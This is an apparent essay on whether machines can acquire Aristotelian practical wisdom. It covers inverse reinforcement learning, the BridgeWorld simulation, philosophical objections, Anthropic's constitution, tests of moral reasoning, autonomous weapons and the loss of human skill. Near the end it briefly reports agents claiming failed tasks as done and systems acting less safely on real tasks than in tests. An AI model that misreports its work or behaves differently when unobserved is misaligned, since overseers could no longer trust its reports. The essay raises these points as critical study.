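In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) compare machine learning with Aristotle's account of virtue. A machine learns when experience improves its performance of a task, much as Aristotle's virtuous person becomes more virtuous through experience. They conclude that a virtuous machine appears possible if its task is to act virtuously. They set aside whether it would be truly moral or only simulate morality, and suggest testing whether people can tell its moral behaviour from a human's.

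The weak point is that somebody has to score virtuous action before a machine can improve at it. Berberich and Diepold say the major challenge is to specify this reward exactly. Their main answer is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an admired person, works out which reward would best explain her behaviour, and then trains on that reward.

Suppose a program watches a senior nurse at the front desk and finds that she sends patients straight to a doctor whenever their chance $p$ of being an emergency is above 0.5%. If $H$ is the harm of leaving an emergency to wait and $C$ the cost of an unnecessary consultation, her threshold is the point at which the two expected losses are equal:

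$$pH=(1-p)C\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{H}{C}=\frac{0.995}{0.005}=199$$

The program has learned from an example how much worse one mistake is than the other, a ratio that a designer would otherwise have to choose. But it would have found the same ratio if the nurse cared nothing for patients and was afraid of complaints. It also can't determine whether 199 is the right number, so someone still has to choose whom it learns from. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture could select its exemplars, perhaps democratically, or that developers could record many ordinary people's behaviour, which they admit would not be consistently good.

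Berberich and Diepold are more convincing about the skill of noticing when a decision is needed. On a crowded bus, it is easy to judge that one should offer an elderly passenger a seat, but harder to notice that she has got on. A program could learn to notice such things from people's reactions or from watching others, but it gets no practice if a designer presents every dilemma ready-made. They therefore insist that moral experience must come from reality, though they concede that realistic simulations may be the best way to train a machine for extreme situations without hurting anyone.

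### Courage, generosity and honesty in BridgeWorld

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) presents such a simulation, called BridgeWorld. It has a central island, where 100 agents live, and four outer islands, one of which has food at any given time. Every day each agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. An agent that falls in drowns unless another agent on the same bridge rescues it, and the rescuer may drown too. Agents can also ask each other where the food is and beg for a share of it. Agents that run out of food starve.

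Each agent has three virtues, each a number between −1 and +1. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceitfulness to truthfulness. An agent with generosity above zero shares its food when asked, and one with honesty above zero truthfully says where food is if it knows. For rescues, the program draws a number between −1 and +1 for the strength of the current, and an agent attempts the rescue if its courage is higher than that number. After each response, the program adjusts the virtue concerned according to whether the agent did well by its measure of flourishing.

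Stenseke compared three measures. One rewarded agents for looking after themselves, another rewarded them for praise and penalised them for blame, and the third mixed selfish and selfless rewards. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same measure. In a baseline, no agent learned. In every version, children of two randomly chosen agents, or sometimes newcomers with random virtues, replaced agents that died. The baseline therefore still selected for agents that survived, much as a genetic algorithm selects against low scores.

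| Measure of flourishing | Deaths per day | Deaths per day with exemplars to copy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 12.3 | not tested |
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 9.2 | 9.0 |

*Averages over ten runs of 1,000 days with 100 agents, converted from the scaled rates that Stenseke reports.*

The agents with mixed rewards clearly did better than those that did not learn. The praised agents may not have done better, because the runs without learning varied enough for chance to explain the difference. Stenseke attributes the praised agents' poor result partly to praise for self-sacrifice, which made them reckless and too generous in a harsh world.

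Aristotle held that courage is a mean between cowardice and recklessness, and BridgeWorld seems to confirm it, but the reason lies in the program. If the current has strength $s$, a rescue succeeds with probability $(1-s)/2$. Success saves one life and failure costs one more, so an attempt is worth $-s$ lives on average. If every agent has courage $c$ and someone is always near enough to help, the average number of lives saved per fall, after subtracting the rescuers who drown, is

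$$\int_{-1}^{c}(-s)\,\frac{ds}{2}=\frac{1-c^2}{4}$$

Cowards ($c=-1$) save nobody, and the utterly reckless ($c=1$) lose one rescuer for every person they save. The best value is zero, the midpoint of the scale, because Stenseke put courage and the current on the same scale and made the odds of a rescue even there.

Stenseke also chose the virtues, decided which request would call on which virtue, and wrote the rewards. Each agent learned three numbers from experience. He acknowledges that real situations aren't labelled with a virtue, that his agents never face a conflict between two virtues, and that they have no access to the death rate he judged them by. An abstract in the University of Gdańsk's *Phronesis in Theory & Practice* (2025) proposes modelling practical wisdom alone instead of many separate virtues. That would remove the labels, but a designer would still have to work out how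 the agent recognises what matters.

The most useful result comes from the selfish agents. They lived in the same world as the others and learned in the same way, yet more of them died than if they had learned nothing, and copying their most successful members made things worse. Better learning made them better at pursuing a bad end, which illustrates the ends claim, that good judgement requires the right ends.

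Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, argued that designers should ask which dispositions a machine needs for its role instead of trying to reproduce human virtue in full, including consciousness. A companion robot for the elderly, for example, needs different dispositions from a self-driving car. On this approach, a machine's "virtue" is whatever makes it good at its job, and someone else has to judge whether the job is worth doing.

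### Situations that come only once

Sullins, in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, raises a problem for any machine that has only its programming and its training to go on:

1. A person meets any real situation of consequence only once.
2. No information about past situations is therefore wholly sufficient for working out the right response to it.
3. A social robot can work out its responses only from its programming and machine learning.
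4. So if people have an ability to respond well that neither programming nor past experience can supply, the robot will lack it.

The argument is valid, but if it required past experience to be wholly sufficient for judging a new case, it would also rule out practical wisdom in people. Jackson had never met Mr B's situation before, and neither had any other judge. If that had made his experience useless, Aristotle would have been wrong to think that practical wisdom grows with experience. Past cases can help with a new one without settling it, and the evidence on bail and medical diagnosis shows that they often help.

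It is still unclear what people add to their past cases. Sullins looks for an answer in John Dewey, an American philosopher who tried to ground practical wisdom in nature. If Dewey succeeded, Sullins suggests, agents other than humans might have it too. His argument is therefore about ability, and it leaves open whether learned experience can be practical wisdom until someone identifies what people add.

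### The nice teenager

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could behave like a nice teenager who has good habits and wants to do the right thing. That is enough in routine situations, but a wise adult also knows when to break a rule and what to do instead. They argue that a machine could not do this, because practical wisdom does not work by rules or generalisations, while a trained system can only act on rules or on probabilities derived from its examples.

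Groff and Symons's second argument concerns conflicts between values. Suppose developers train a system on examples of respect for persons and on examples of fairness, and a hospital then has to share out scarce treatment. The system needs to know which value should come first. If a third set of examples teaches it that, it still needs to know when to apply the third lesson. In a lighter example, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then gets the chance to fulfil a lifelong wish by hearing his favourite band play in a distant town. A teenager might insist that he keep his promise, while some adults would forgive him for going.

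The regress about values is a form of Kant's regress about rules, and people escape it without consulting a third lesson. A network may escape it the same way, since one set of weights can make a consideration count for more in some situations than in others. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear changed with the reason for the killing, although the system had no separate stage for ranking reasons. Groff and Symons could object that such a ranking is arbitrary because it only reproduces what people in the training data would say. That worry about conformity is fair, but it concerns the source of the verdicts rather than the ability to rank.

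Groff and Symons's claim that wisdom can't consist in generalising from examples is harder to assess, because they make it part of the definition. They hold that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise can't be captured by describing regular sequences, and they accept that this rules out the common philosophical view that such regularities underlie everything that happens. If Churchland is right that human judgement comes from trained connections in the brain, their argument denies wisdom to people as well as machines. On their view, no test could show that a machine was wise, because any success would count as very good habit. Their objection is then about whether the machine has this power, while a patient may care mainly about what it decides.

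As a practical matter, they also would not let a machine with a nice teenager's judgement make high-risk decisions in combat or medicine, because they would not let a person with that judgement make them. Their examples are chatbots from 2022, including one trained on 19 rules that it could not weigh against each other. Tests are needed to find out whether current systems still judge like teenagers.

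### Involvement, stakes and responsibility

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that learners start with rules and move beyond them only if they become emotionally involved. A competent performer chooses a plan, feels responsible for it, and takes its success or failure to heart. The brothers argued that a computer can never become an expert because it is always detached.

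This may be true of people, but it isn't true of all machines. AlphaGo Zero far surpassed human players at Go without caring whether it won. But every game of Go ends with a clear result, and a decision like Jackson's does not. In such cases a judge may learn something from regret that she couldn't learn from a score, because she can regret what a patient lost even when she still thinks the decision was right. Dreyfus's argument is therefore strongest for decisions with the poorest feedback.

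A related objection is that a machine has no ends of its own. In Aristotle's account, practical wisdom concerns what is good or bad for human beings, including the person deliberating. Nothing is good or bad for a machine that has no life to lose. *Why machines cannot be moral* similarly argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person making it, and that machines could at best provide a shallow imitation of ethics. Advice about whether to live without a leg, for example, carries more weight from someone who has had to face the choice.

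But a personal stake in a decision is not always an advantage. A court would not let Jackson hear the case if he stood to gain from its outcome. Like Mr B, he had a body and would one day die, and this may have helped him see what an operation under sedation would mean. If so, a machine would need to learn the same thing some other way, perhaps from what patients write and say. The objection shows that the machine would have no reasons of its own to care, but not that its decisions would be worse.

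Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, adds that people don't choose their final ends either. In Aristotle's view, everyone by nature wants to flourish, and people deliberate only about how. Yang thinks a sufficiently advanced machine could likewise have enough control over its decisions for responsibility, even if a designer fixed its ultimate goal. But responsibility also requires knowing what one is doing, including what matters morally about it, and Yang argues that this knowledge partly consists of properly formed fear, shame and pity. A machine without feelings can't meet that condition. The hospital can accept this conclusion and still use the program, provided that a person remains responsible for what it does.

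| Objection | Would a machine decide badly? | Would it lack virtue? | Would it escape responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations of consequence come once (Sullins) | yes, if people have something beyond experience | not addressed | not addressed |
| Wisdom is not generalisation (Groff and Symons) | yes, outside routine situations | yes | not addressed |
| Expertise needs involvement (Dreyfus) | yes, but not in Go | not addressed | not addressed |
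| A machine has nothing at stake | not necessarily | yes | possibly |
| A machine has no formed emotions (Yang) | possibly, if feeling is needed to notice what matters | yes | yes |

*What each objection would establish if it succeeded.*

### Wisdom in the people around the machine

Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, look for practical wisdom mainly in the people who build and use a machine. They think it combines breadth of knowledge and skill with metacognitive awareness, which means knowing the limits of one's abilities and situation. Both components come in degrees, so a person can be wise about tennis but foolish about money.

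Karlan and Allen begin with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its network had been trained on more driving than a person could see in a lifetime, but that experience had not taught it to classify the woman crossing with her bicycle as a pedestrian. The employee in the driver's seat had mostly been looking at her phone, because the car had driven well until then. Neither she nor the car detected in time that the car could not handle the situation. A loan officer with the awareness Karlan and Allen describe would know that lending programs can discriminate, and would double-check when one rejected a minority applicant.

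They extend the idea to everyone involved. Microsoft's designers released the chatbot Tay in 2016 to learn from Twitter users, and had to withdraw it within 24 hours because it repeated racist and sexist abuse. Anyone who knew Twitter could have foreseen the abuse. Companies that advertise an algorithm as safe make a similar mistake, since safety also depends on how people use it.

This is sound advice where the warning signs are visible. It helps less with the man whose torn aorta looked like a minor complaint, because neither he nor the program gave the nurse any reason to take a second look. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues want to give the machine itself more metacognition, including the ability to recognise what it doesn't know and to seek other perspectives. This would meet part of the need. It is worth building, and nobody should assume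 machines already have it, because the language models answered questions they should have declined and the agents reported failed tasks as done.

Other philosophers keep the full Aristotelian standard but use it as an ideal to guide design. Vallor, in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, lists what practical wisdom combines, including moral perception, suitable emotion, imagination and choice, and says that artificial agents have none of these. The closest she finds is the skill of systems like AlphaGo at reaching a given goal, but these systems gain no grasp of the world outside the game however many games they play. She compares designing a wise robot to designing a legal-aid program with the wisdom of a Supreme Court justice. She still defends the project as a regulative ideal, a standard that guides people even though they can't reach it, because it exposes designs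 that oversimplify ethics. Sullins, in *Artificial phronēsis*, likewise calls it an ultimate goal and says that real systems will fall far short of it for the foreseeable future.

A critic of the front-desk program can use an ideal of this kind to ask what the program fails to notice. The ideal is less useful to the hospital deciding whether to switch the program on, because the nurses fall short of the ideal too.

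### A constitution that asks for judgement

The AI company Anthropic explicitly aims to cultivate judgement in a commercial system. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it favours good values and judgement over strict rules in most matters, and explains its reasons to the model. The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic recognises that rules are more predictable and harder to talk a system out of, and favours them where mistakes would be worst.

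The reason for preferring judgement is close to Aristotle's and Kant's, that no one can write a rule for every situation. Groff and Symons think high-risk decisions most need wisdom, while Anthropic makes exceptions of some of the gravest and removes them from the model's discretion. Both positions make sense if one doubts that the system is wise. A prohibition works when the forbidden act is easy to identify and nearly always wrong, like building a biological weapon. A prohibition would not have helped Jackson, because both operating and not operating could have been wrong.

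The constitution describes what Anthropic wants its training to achieve, but is not evidence that the training achieves it. A model might merely recite a text about judgement, as Aristotle's young students recited first principles. Only its behaviour in particular situations could show that it does more than recite.

Independent tests have had mixed results. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues asked Americans to rate ethical advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This is remarkable because people often call the ability to give such advice uniquely human, but the ratings measure readers' impressions, and fluent advice can impress readers even when it is wrong.

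In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored how well language models identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgement and recognised missing information. On familiar short cases, the models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. On new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than those people. Newer models were much steadier in a later test with a thousand noisy cases, so this weakness may be shrinking, but steadiness under noise is only one part of competence.

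These results are evidence against the claim that machines can't handle moral particulars at all. They are weaker evidence about practical wisdom, because somebody had already written down every case, and no model had to live with the consequences or follow a patient through several weeks of decisions. A system can also give the right answer in a test but act differently when it has a task to finish, as happened with the agents that became less safe after gaining experience from harmless work.

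### Ideal judges and actual soldiers

Whether a machine can stand in for practical wisdom depends on whose wisdom it has to match. No current machine has been shown to meet the standard of Aristotle's wise person, which few people would meet either. But a machine with obvious faults might meet the standard set by the people who now make the decisions.

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that only a human being can understand a situation, feel compassion and weigh the value of a life. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller replies that these critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly, resists anger and fear, and acts on what he has decided. Decades of psychological research suggest that this soldier is largely fictional, and that real soldiers are tired and frightened and misread what they see.

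A fair comparison has to set a real machine against real humans rather than imaginary ones. But evidence that soldiers judge badly doesn't show that a machine judges better. Showing that requires comparing the two on the same decisions, which Maathuis's experiment on proportionality did not do.

A lower error rate would not settle the matter either, because it also matters whether the errors are correlated. Suppose each of 100 commanders has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a certain kind of clinic for a command post. On average, ten of them will attack one. If all 100 instead use the same program, which has a 5% chance of having learned that mistake, the average falls to five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 will attack a clinic. A military that feared destroying 100 clinics might therefore prefer to rely on the commanders, even though they would make more mistakes on average.

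The law of war uses the standard of a reasonable commander, who need not be perfectly wise but must decide better than a panicking soldier. A machine that met this standard could make the commander's decisions, but it could not take over his responsibility, because no court can punish a program and a program has no disgrace to fear. Heller's argument therefore counts against the claim that a machine could never decide as well as a soldier, but not against the demand that a person be held responsible for the deaths.

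### What people lose by not deciding

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman think there would be a reason to hesitate before handing decisions to machines even if machines decided as well as people and without bias. As Yang sets out their argument, people develop practical wisdom by exercising it, and exercising it is part of living well as well as a way to make good decisions. If machines take over decisions about hiring, loans and the sharing of resources, people lose that practice and might become worse at judging anything else, even if loans become fairer.

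Yang replies that people will not hand over so much of their judgement that it does damage. Machines can't bear responsibility, so the people who use them remain answerable for the results and have a reason to keep deliberating. Working with an artificial adviser could then give them more chances to exercise judgement. A doctor who had to defend her decision about Mr B against objections generated by a program might think harder than she would alone.

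Responsibility does not reliably make people pay attention. The employee in the Uber car was supposed to supervise it, but she was looking at her phone. Responsibility can even encourage people to defer to a program, because someone who has to answer for a decision may feel safest following the program's recommendation. Some of the judges in Albright's bail study may have done this.

Eisikovits and Feldman's worry applies more to some kinds of practice than to others, because not all practice produces skill. A bail judge may lose little by making fewer decisions, whereas the nurses who could recognise infections in newborn babies would lose a lot. The decisions that are easiest to delegate, with many cases and clear outcomes, are also the ones people learn most from.

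At the front desk, a nurse might see 5,000 patients a year. If the program handled the clear cases and passed her only the doubtful 2%, she would see 100. These would be the hardest cases, and she would miss the thousands of ordinary sore throats and sprains from which a nurse learns what an unusual one looks like. An experienced nurse could rely on her earlier practice for some years, but her successor would have none. Karlan and Allen propose low-risk workspaces in which people can practise and fail safely, and a simulator could supply some of the ordinary cases the new nurse would miss. It would help less with a decision like the one about Mr B, where a trainee needs criticism from someone whose judgement is already good.

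The loss would eventually affect the program as well. Senior doctors wrote its answer key, and they have to revise it when the guidance changes or an outbreak begins. After a generation of delegating to the program, the senior doctors would never have sorted patients without it, and they might no longer be able to tell when its answers were wrong.
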